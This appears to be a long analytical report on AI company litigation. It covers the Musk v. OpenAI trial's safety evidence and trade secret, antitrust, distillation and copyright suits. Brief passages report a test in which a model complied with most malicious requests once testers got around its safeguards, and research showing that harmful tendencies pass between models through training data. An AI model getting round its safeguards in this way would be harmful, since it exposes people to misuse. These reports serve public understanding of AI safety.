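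Musk said he would appeal because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. There appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet. The verdict also left open the antitrust claims that might go to a second phase in the trial court. If Musk did win on appeal, a new trial could finally address whether OpenAI broke its promises.

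### The review that Altman allegedly tried to skip

The most specific safety evidence in the trial was Murati's testimony that Altman told her a new model could skip a safety review. The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI's deployment safety board, which examines risky releases, was responsible for the review. According to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

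According to Murati, then, the model was reviewed. One of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion depends on that assumption, and Murati's testimony contradicts the first half of it. The second half, about misleading colleagues, is serious by itself, since her extra phone call or message to Kwon may be the only reason the review took place.

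Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified about the episode. According to Local News Matters, they said the release had caused no safety problems but showed OpenAI putting commercial success ahead of safety, which could be disastrous with more powerful models.

This confirmed fact was public well before the New Yorker article. The Wall Street Journal had published the essentials in March 2025, more than a year before the trial, including the contradiction between Altman and the company's top lawyer. It had also reported that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. Musk's lawyers questioned McCauley about a March 2025 Journal article in her deposition, but Gonzalez Rogers excluded the answers that quoted it, ruling that they were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof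 that they are true.

Murati told the story under oath, but her testimony did not establish how many other models had been released without a review, what the safety board found when it examined GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman could have misunderstood his own lawyers. A regulator would probably ask these questions next. Musk's team had little need to ask them once it had a witness willing to call Altman's statement untrue.

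Murati said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She may have meant that she was not accusing OpenAI of building dangerous products. But when an executive gets conflicting answers about whether a safety check applies, that management problem is also relevant to safety.

### What the directors did not know

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure, which it could do only if the company's managers kept it informed. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She described resistance to oversight, repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Toner gave similar evidence, and both said they could not do their job of overseeing the for-profit company.

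The clearest example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing it "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. A board can't ask whether a major product is ready for release if it only hears about it afterward.

Toner had made most of these accusations two years earlier. In a podcast in May 2024, she said directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The same month, she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior managers had complained to the board of a "toxic culture of lying". DW reported that Molo read that phrase to Altman at the trial. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) also noted that such criticisms were not new.

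All of this counts as confirmed. Zilis's testimony adds some support to Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch, but Zilis is not a neutral source, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Much of the rest concerns Altman's honesty in general. That matters for safety because OpenAI's structure relied on directors being able to believe their chief executive, but outsiders can learn little from it about how OpenAI tests a model.

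### Disbanded safety teams and a test in India

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI became more focused on products and less on research while she was there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

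In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both Campbell's team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. OpenAI offered their members the chance to find other jobs there, but about half of Campbell's team left, according to Sarkari Forms. Campbell also left, because she saw no role in which she could continue the work. She told jurors that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work, Piedmont Exedra reported.

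News organisations had already covered the end of both teams in 2024. Campbell added her view of the consequences and an estimate of how many people left. OpenAI could reply that safety researchers might be more useful in product teams, and closing a team does not prove that its work stopped. The trial evidence could not settle this because nobody compared OpenAI's safety research before and after the change.

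Campbell also testified about GPT-4's release in India through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This too was already public. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. A former employee had therefore already prompted the company's admission by speaking to a newspaper, which was far less expensive than a federal trial.

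### Sutskever's memo and Brockman's diary

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo to fellow directors before they fired Altman. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other, according to Peters. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, Bloomberg Government reported.

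The memo's existence was already known, but the lawsuit made this passage public in late 2025, when a transcript of Sutskever's deposition appeared in the court file. The passage is about how Altman treated other executives, so it is relevant to safety mainly because it helps explain why directors stopped relying on him.

The memo is also weaker as independent support for Murati than it appears, because Sutskever said in his deposition that many of its screenshots came from her. Toner and McCauley read the memo as directors, so some of the testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the two directors that Altman was dishonest goes back to the same source. However, McCauley also said that other senior leaders had raised concerns, and Molo told the jury that seven former OpenAI officials considered Altman untrustworthy.

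Discovery also brought out Brockman's private diary. In a note from late 2017, he wrote that he could not say OpenAI was committed to being a nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B Corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) Two months earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Gonzalez Rogers cited both documents when she let the case go to trial. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively.

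Nobody outside the company could have read Brockman's diary without discovery, and Musk's lawyers found it very useful. But the entries quoted in court had little to do with safety. They were about ownership, commitment and his own future. In one he asked when he would "ever have a chance to be free and truly own my destiny." One can still argue that his doubts mattered to everyone, because a nonprofit would release models more cautiously.

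### Plans for a "second key"

The most interesting safety documents date from the months before OpenAI's founding. In October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would start with himself and Musk and might add three people within a year. He called it the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous", apparently comparing it to a lock that no one can open alone. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

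In November 2015 Altman described a more formal plan, in which the organisation's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied about the corporate structure, suggesting a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it. That suggestion fits poorly with his later complaint that OpenAI had stopped being a nonprofit.

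The October email appears not to have been public before. The November exchange was already at least partly public, since OpenAI had published Musk's reply in December 2024 to show that he once favoured a for-profit company. A June 2015 email, in which Altman wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement", had been public since Musk's first complaint.

Outsiders can compare these emails with the deployment safety board, although the emails are proposals from people who had not yet hired a research team and cannot show how OpenAI behaved later. In 2015 Altman wanted a body with the power to stop a dangerous release. If Murati is right, in 2023 he wrongly told a colleague that a model could be released without consulting such a body. Musk's lawyers could have asked two questions whose answers would be more useful to a legislator than either email: when the 2015 proposal turned into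 the 2023 arrangement, and who now has the authority to refuse a release.

### What the published exhibits were about

The Verge's list contains 83 exhibits released between April 29 and May 1. Sorted by main subject, they divide roughly as follows.

| Main subject | Exhibits |
|---|---|
| Donations, rent, taxes, equipment and investment | 37 |
| Ownership, control and corporate structure | 24 |
| Personal relations, recruiting and rival companies | 11 |
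| Founding mission and openness | 9 |
| Safety practice | 2 |

Of the 83, 72 (about 87%) are about money, control or personal relations. The two in the last row are the emails about the safety board and the bylaws. None describes a test of a model or a decision about whether a model was safe enough to release.

Some exhibits could go in another row. The "second key" email, for example, also included a request to Musk for $100 million. A generous count of safety evidence would add several exhibits from the mission row, such as OpenAI's 2018 charter, which has a passage on long-term safety. It would also include a 2016 exchange that began when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called open-sourcing AI "actually very dangerous". Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied "Yup." Even if every exhibit in the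 mission row counted as safety evidence, the total would be 11 out of 83. A few emails also appear twice under different numbers.

The list stops before Murati, Toner, Campbell and Sutskever gave evidence, so it probably understates the share of safety material in the whole trial. Musk was on the stand for most of the period it covers, and his money was a natural subject. The deadline for suing also shaped the evidence. Both sides needed documents showing what Musk gave, what he was promised and when he learned of OpenAI's plans. A lease payment or a text about Microsoft's investment could help establish those facts, but a safety test could not.

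The public's attention often went to even more personal evidence. Jurors saw a text exchange from Altman's brief removal in 2023, in which he asked whether things were going well or badly and Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange inspired many internet jokes, according to Fortune. Fortune (2026) reported that pretrial documents included a message in which Altman called Musk "my hero" and said that Musk's public attacks hurt.

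### The limits on testimony about AI's dangers

Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers before testimony began that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. She had already decided how much jurors could hear from Musk's AI safety expert, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

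Russell offered four opinions. He considered AI powerful and transformative. He thought it posed substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social harm unless people learned more about how to control it. He argued that companies and governments had strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. He believed the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them properly.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four. The Decoder reported that its lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as speculative and alarmist. The Midas Project, a civil society group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of a double standard, because OpenAI had itself warned of such dangers. Altman had signed the same public statement on extinction risk as Russell in 2023.

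In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three opinions and excluded the fourth. She found the general risks of AI relevant to Musk's argument that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. The fourth opinion, on catastrophe, relied on estimates of the probability of human extinction, which Musk's lawyers confirmed Russell did not adopt as his own. An expert cannot simply pass on other people's unsworn statements. She also thought the estimates might unfairly prejudice the jury.

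According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer had made a similar point at a March hearing, citing a risk of 1% to 3% a year over ten years and warning that jurors might start worrying about their own families. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would add up to between about 10% and 26% over the decade, and a juror who believed that might well find it hard to concentrate on a dispute about donations.

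Molo tried again during the trial, telling the judge that "we all could die because of AI". According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she replied that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that she also found it ironic that Musk had started a company in the same field despite these risks.

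On the stand, Russell discussed bias, job losses, misinformation and psychological harm to some chatbot users. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the race to develop it was itself a source of risk. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a particular founding commitment.

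The court was probably right to exclude the extinction estimates, and the public lost little, since Russell has explained the views behind them in books and lectures for years. It mattered much more that Russell, Musk's only expert on AI technology, gave no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. Musk's lawyers evidently thought they could make their case without one. If Russell had studied OpenAI's test results and release decisions and testified about them, the trial might have produced the kind of evidence that the judges in the Listerine and Tylenol cases examined.

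In other rulings, Gonzalez Rogers excluded evidence about how OpenAI governs itself, in some cases at Musk's request. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's firing, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had not found that concerns about product safety led to it. This would have helped OpenAI answer Toner and McCauley. Musk objected, and Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the findings because she did not want a second trial about the investigation. She also excluded OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring.

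OpenAI in turn persuaded the judge to exclude a former executive's social media posts from May 17, 2024 about his reasons for leaving. The date and description match posts by Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The jurors could not read the posts, although they were public. Each side used the rules to exclude safety evidence that hurt its case, as litigants generally do.

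### How OpenAI answered

Altman denied being dishonest but said little about the details. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." Asked about Murati's accusation, he said he did not want to comment on her exact words. Because the jurors decided the case on the deadline for filing suit, nobody ruled on whether Altman or Murati was right about the safety review.

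In his broader defence, he testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely, according to Axios. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and Microsoft's lawyer asked Schizer in cross-examination whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that a board doing its job properly could have obtained more. Campbell accepted that commercial products need enormous computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

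The money argument is plausible but separate from the question of safety, because a company can need billions of dollars and still send every model through its safety board. OpenAI would have had to show that its reviews worked well in practice. Miller (2026) reported that OpenAI called witnesses to rebut the claim that it had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, its "chief futurist" Joshua Achiam, recalled that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety.

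OpenAI also argued that Musk was the greater danger. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI. Bloomberg Government reported his recollection that when his co-founders asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to his control of the company when he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. Emails from September 2017 support the general point. Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, but in the same message they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either.

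Some of Musk's own witnesses helped OpenAI. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Campbell said she had signed the employees' letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Their choices suggest that people who knew about Altman's faults still thought the alternatives might be worse, though this does not make him honest.

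### Questions about xAI

Before the trial, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about xAI's business and competitive practices and about its chatbot, Grok. She refused a blanket exclusion because his role at a competitor bore on his credibility and financial motives, but she said she would not allow a second trial about xAI. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk invited more questions by presenting himself as a defender of safety, and he lost a fight to exclude xAI's safety record.

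OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk said that it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem. Savitt then asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety protocols. Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe, a claim that would also apply to xAI.

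When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Developers publish such documents to describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* explains that "safety card" is an informal name for what OpenAI calls a system card, and that xAI calls its version a "model card". Musk may have been puzzled by the name, but since he was suing partly over a safety mission, he should have been able to discuss the main public record of OpenAI's safety tests.

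Campbell's testimony did more damage because Musk's side had called her to show OpenAI's decline. She said the approach to safety at xAI, Musk's company, was probably inferior to OpenAI's. She had worked at OpenAI but not at xAI, so this was an informed outsider's opinion.

Jurors learned very little about how xAI tests Grok. Savitt suggested that xAI had trained the chatbot on racist and sexist material, and Musk replied that reading such things does not make someone racist or sexist. Axios noted that, in the first days of the trial, nobody had mentioned Grok's record of posting racist messages and producing sexual images of people without their consent. The press had covered those failures extensively. Perhaps the most valuable new statement about xAI was Musk's acknowledgment that its training had partly used distillation from OpenAI's models.

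Savitt only needed to make Musk look inconsistent, and a few good questions were enough. Examining xAI's testing thoroughly would have taken time away from the deadline defence, which won the case, and might also have encouraged Molo to ask OpenAI for the same records.

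## Trade secret, contract, antitrust and copyright suits between AI developers

Musk could question witnesses about safety reviews because he accused OpenAI of betraying a charitable mission, and few rivals have a claim like that. AI developers more often accuse each other of stealing trade secrets or shutting out competitors. They might also sue over a broken contract or copied work. Each type of claim lets the plaintiff's lawyers see a different part of the defendant's files.

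### What lawyers can ask for

Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas explained how Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery in federal court in his *Order* (2026) on a dispute between xAI and OpenAI. Lawyers can demand material only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Courts judge proportionality by considering how important the issues are, how much money is at stake, what each side can afford, and whether the material would help enough to justify the burden of producing it. Lawyers cannot demand communications protected by legal privilege. A company that refuses any other request has to show what is wrong with it.

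Until December 2015, a judge who saw a good reason could allow discovery on the general subject of a lawsuit, even if the material had no bearing on a particular claim. Judges no longer have that power, and they can't order a company to hand over documents just because the public ought to see them.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wrote a memo complaining that safety testers had only three days with a new model. The memo would obviously be relevant if a rival sued the developer for advertising months of testing. In a suit over stolen code, it would have no bearing on the theft, and the developer could probably refuse to produce it.

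### Trade secrets: xAI v. OpenAI

A plaintiff under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, such as Waymo in its suit against Uber, must prove that the defendant improperly took, used or disclosed valuable secrets and that the plaintiff took reasonable measures to keep them secret. When the defendant is a departing worker's new employer, the plaintiff must also connect the employer to the theft, for example by showing that a manager asked for the files or knew where they came from.

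How well a developer protects its work matters in a trade secret suit. It also matters for safety, because a thief who obtains a powerful model could remove its safeguards. But the security at issue is mostly the plaintiff's own, and the plaintiff has to argue that its precautions were good while also explaining how an employee got past them.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, about a month after suing its own former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about Grok to personal storage in July, soon after accepting a job at OpenAI, and had admitted taking files when xAI confronted him in August. It also accused another engineer of sending source code from a work laptop to a personal device.

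When Judge Lin dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI, she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had only listed eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In her final dismissal on June 15, 2026, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets about Grok or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, Claims Journal reported. Stanciuc explained that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the Act does not forbid. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July.

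If xAI's account is right, an engineer at a leading AI company could copy some of its most valuable files to a personal account, and the company confronted him only weeks later. A regulator would find that useful to know, but it is an unproven allegation from a company that wanted the theft to sound serious. The public learned even less about OpenAI's security. A safety regulator might have asked whether OpenAI checks that new staff arrive without a former employer's files, which xAI would have needed discovery to find out. It might also have asked how OpenAI stops its own staff from leaving with its files, which xAI had little reason to ask.

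A criminal case revealed more about security inside a large AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work when he was in China. These details can show other AI companies which weaknesses to fix. Prosecutors had to prove exactly how Ding took the files, whereas xAI's case failed because the company could not tie the alleged theft to OpenAI.

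### Apple's suit and OpenAI's countersuit

Apple's case against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, has already gone further than xAI's. In a 41-page complaint, Apple accused OpenAI of "a coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", a passage that JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) quotes in part. Apple also named OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Yew Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that they used its secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices and coached new recruits to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

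OpenAI denies this in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), writing that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It also argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft, an argument that succeeded against xAI.

Judge Edward Davila nevertheless granted Apple some early discovery on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to hand over the scripts, checklists and guides it used to interview Apple employees for its hardware and robotics teams, along with the copies it had already made of employees' devices. Apple could also question Tan, Liu and one other person under oath.

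At this early stage of the case, Davila refused a request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He wrote that OpenAI's fear that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous." He also postponed any request that relied on the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he considered too vague. A party seeking OpenAI's model safety tests would need a very good argument, given how careful the judge was about battery research in a case about hardware.

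At a hearing the next day, Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the former Apple employees from using Apple's secrets at OpenAI (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). He called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy 14 employees' devices for examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

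OpenAI had meanwhile made a similar accusation against Apple. It said a former employee had taken files to Apple, sent more than a hundred of them to personal accounts, and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it found no evidence of this. In late November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of taking its secrets and targeting suppliers that work with both companies, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft* (2026).

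Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) noted that discovery could force the two companies to reveal how they recruit staff, develop hardware and protect confidential information. Only the last has much to do with AI safety. By accusing its former employee, OpenAI also suggested that someone inside the company could take sensitive files out of it. That does not show that someone could steal a model the same way, because a large model's files are enormous and companies usually guard them more closely than product drawings. A regulator could still reasonably ask about that risk next.

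Another company, iyO, has a case against OpenAI over hardware. It won a preliminary injunction that bars OpenAI from using the name "io" for its devices, and in March 2026 it added claims of trade secret theft, as MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The injunction rests on trademark law, where the main question is whether customers would confuse the two names, so an AI company can lose such a dispute without anyone examining its models.

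### Antitrust: xAI v. Apple and OpenAI

X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. They said the deal made ChatGPT the only AI chatbot integrated into the phone's operating system and unfairly excluded Grok. Apple and OpenAI replied that the deal was never exclusive, and OpenAI called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

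Federal antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. It also forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals instead of offering a better product. A plaintiff usually has to define the market, show the defendant's power in it and explain how the conduct harmed competition, so contracts, market research and internal discussions of competitors are relevant. An antitrust plaintiff can therefore often demand more material than a trade secret plaintiff can, but most of that material is about business.

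Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss X Corp's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI in November 2025 but said his decision was not a judgment on the merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). The companies then fought over documents so often that the court file had more than 135 entries before the case was five months old.

In one dispute, xAI sought OpenAI's source code, arguing that it needed the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once, into the iPhone. OpenAI had already supplied technical information about the software connections between ChatGPT and Apple's system. It also offered not to argue that its code made integrating other chatbots technically infeasible, but xAI rejected the compromise.

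In January 2026 Ray ruled that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that even if it were relevant, xAI would first have to look for what it needed in less sensitive material. The decision was sensible, because a company should not be able to read a competitor's code by suing over a distribution deal. The public also lost little, because xAI wanted to know about integration and its lawyers would have had no reason to look for safety problems.

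The ruling on Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, mattered more for safety. xAI asked the court to make him a custodian, arguing that he had probably sent or received relevant documents. OpenAI called the request a "fishing expedition" because he had worked on a different project.

The court sided with OpenAI in early February 2026, in a ruling quoted in 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. The court found that Leike's documents were at best minimally relevant, because he had no part in the Apple project and left OpenAI around the time of the deal. Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, the month after he resigned.

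Leike's files may be among the most useful at OpenAI for anyone studying its safety decisions, because they might show what his team asked for, what it received and which warnings managers rejected. But even if xAI had won, OpenAI would have searched them using terms the two sides had already agreed on for a case about Apple and chatbots. That search would probably have missed an email about safety research having too little computing power.

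The court has been more willing to add people who were close to the disputed deal. In May it made Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, a custodian, but not its chief executive, Tim Cook, according to 9to5Mac's *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit*. South Korea refused xAI's request for documents from Kakao, which runs a popular messaging app there, because the request was too broad.

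Safety could still become relevant through a defence. In many antitrust cases, the defendant can answer evidence of harm to competition by showing that its conduct had a legitimate benefit. If OpenAI argued that Apple preferred ChatGPT because it was less likely than Grok to produce offensive or dangerous answers, xAI could demand the tests behind that claim, and OpenAI could demand Grok's. Neither side appears to have pursued this argument. OpenAI may prefer the simpler argument that the deal was never exclusive.

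After the settlement with Apple in September, only the claims against OpenAI remain. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear them in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. The public could learn a lot from that trial about how OpenAI negotiates with phone makers, but will probably learn much less about safety than it did from Musk's first trial.

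### Contracts and distillation

A plaintiff in a contract case generally has to prove that the two sides had an agreement, that the defendant broke it and that the plaintiff suffered a loss. Rival AI developers often have an agreement because anyone who uses a commercial model accepts its terms of service. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms all restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

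These terms cover distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

Musk admitted at trial that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. This might have led to a contract claim, but OpenAI does not appear to have sued xAI over it.

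No leading AI developer appears to have sued another over distillation in 2026, although some have made serious accusations. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic responded by improving its detection and calling on governments and the industry to act.

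Developers likely have several reasons for not suing. A US judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China, and a developer that finds suspicious accounts can close them the same day. It may be hard to prove who controlled the accounts or how much the copying cost. A developer that sues over distillation may also have to explain where its own training data came from.

The law is uncertain too. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, who had handled Waymo v. Uber, dismissed X Corp.'s claim that the data company Bright Data had broken X's terms by copying public posts. He found that federal copyright law overrode the claim because X was trying to control who could copy posts it did not own. An AI developer could face the same objection if it does not own its model's answers. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users whatever rights exist in ChatGPT's answers.

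Distillation may matter for safety because a developer can copy a rival model's abilities without copying its precautions. Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model in 2025 and found that it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This result fits Anthropic's argument but does not prove it, because DeepSeek may have done less safety training whether or not it used distillation.

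Copying could also pass on unwanted traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model with a preference for owls could pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers containing no reference to owls. Harmful tendencies spread in a similar way. But the effect required both models to start from the same base model, which would rarely be true of competitors' products.

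However, a model trained on a rival's refusals may also learn to refuse dangerous requests. Developers' efforts to prevent distillation can also make their models harder for outsiders to study. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, though safety researchers would have liked to read it.

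A lawsuit over distillation could be unusually informative because the plaintiff would need the defendant's training data, prompts and account records to prove copying. Lawyers might learn whether the defendant had deliberately filtered out the refusals, which would be very useful to know for safety. They would have less reason to ask how the defendant tested the finished model, so the memo about three days of testing would probably remain irrelevant unless the contract also covered safety.

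### Copyright: Thomson Reuters v. Ross

An earlier case involving a much smaller company, Ross Intelligence, is a clear example of one competitor suing another over AI training data. Ross was building an AI search engine for lawyers and asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross then bought about 25,000 question-and-answer memos from a contractor, LegalEase. LegalEase's lawyers had based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court decisions. Ross used the memos to train its product. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020.

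A copyright plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected material. The defendant can argue that the copying was fair use, which US courts judge by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. The central questions are therefore where the training data came from and whether the new product could replace the old one.

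In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. He found two factors in Ross's favour, because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross did not show them to its users. But Ross had copied them for a commercial purpose, to build a substitute for Westlaw, and Bibas considered the effect on the market the most important factor. In 2023 he had instead left most of these questions for a jury. He noted that Ross's product was not generative AI, so the ruling may not apply to a chatbot that writes new text.

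Bibas let Ross appeal before trial on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether the copying was fair use. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, heard arguments in December 2025. Its decision matters to AI developers because the case concerns training an AI product that competes with the source of its data, but a ruling for either side would provide little information about safety.

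The case revealed that after Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, Ross got much of the same material through a contractor. A regulator concerned about dangerous training data might want to know that a developer can get around a refusal this way. But Thomson Reuters had no reason to ask how often Ross's product misled lawyers or how Ross tested it, since neither answer would help prove copying.

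### Authors and publishers against OpenAI

Authors and news organisations have obtained more information about AI training than Thomson Reuters did. Their suits against OpenAI are not strictly competitor suits, because novelists and newspapers do not sell rival AI models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing that suit together with similar ones in New York.

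These plaintiffs have to ask what OpenAI copied, and they can also ask whether it knew the copying was illegal. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, compared with a normal maximum of $30,000, so the plaintiffs have good reason to look for embarrassing discussions of training data.

In 2024, court filings revealed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books, called "books1" and "books2", that it had used to train GPT-3. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that sued OpenAI, said the collections probably contained more than 100,000 published books. OpenAI explained that it had stopped using them and deleted them in 2022. It later claimed that its reasons for deleting them were privileged.

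In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs internal messages about the deletion. Some were from a Slack channel that staff had first named "excise-libgen". LibGen is short for Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated books.

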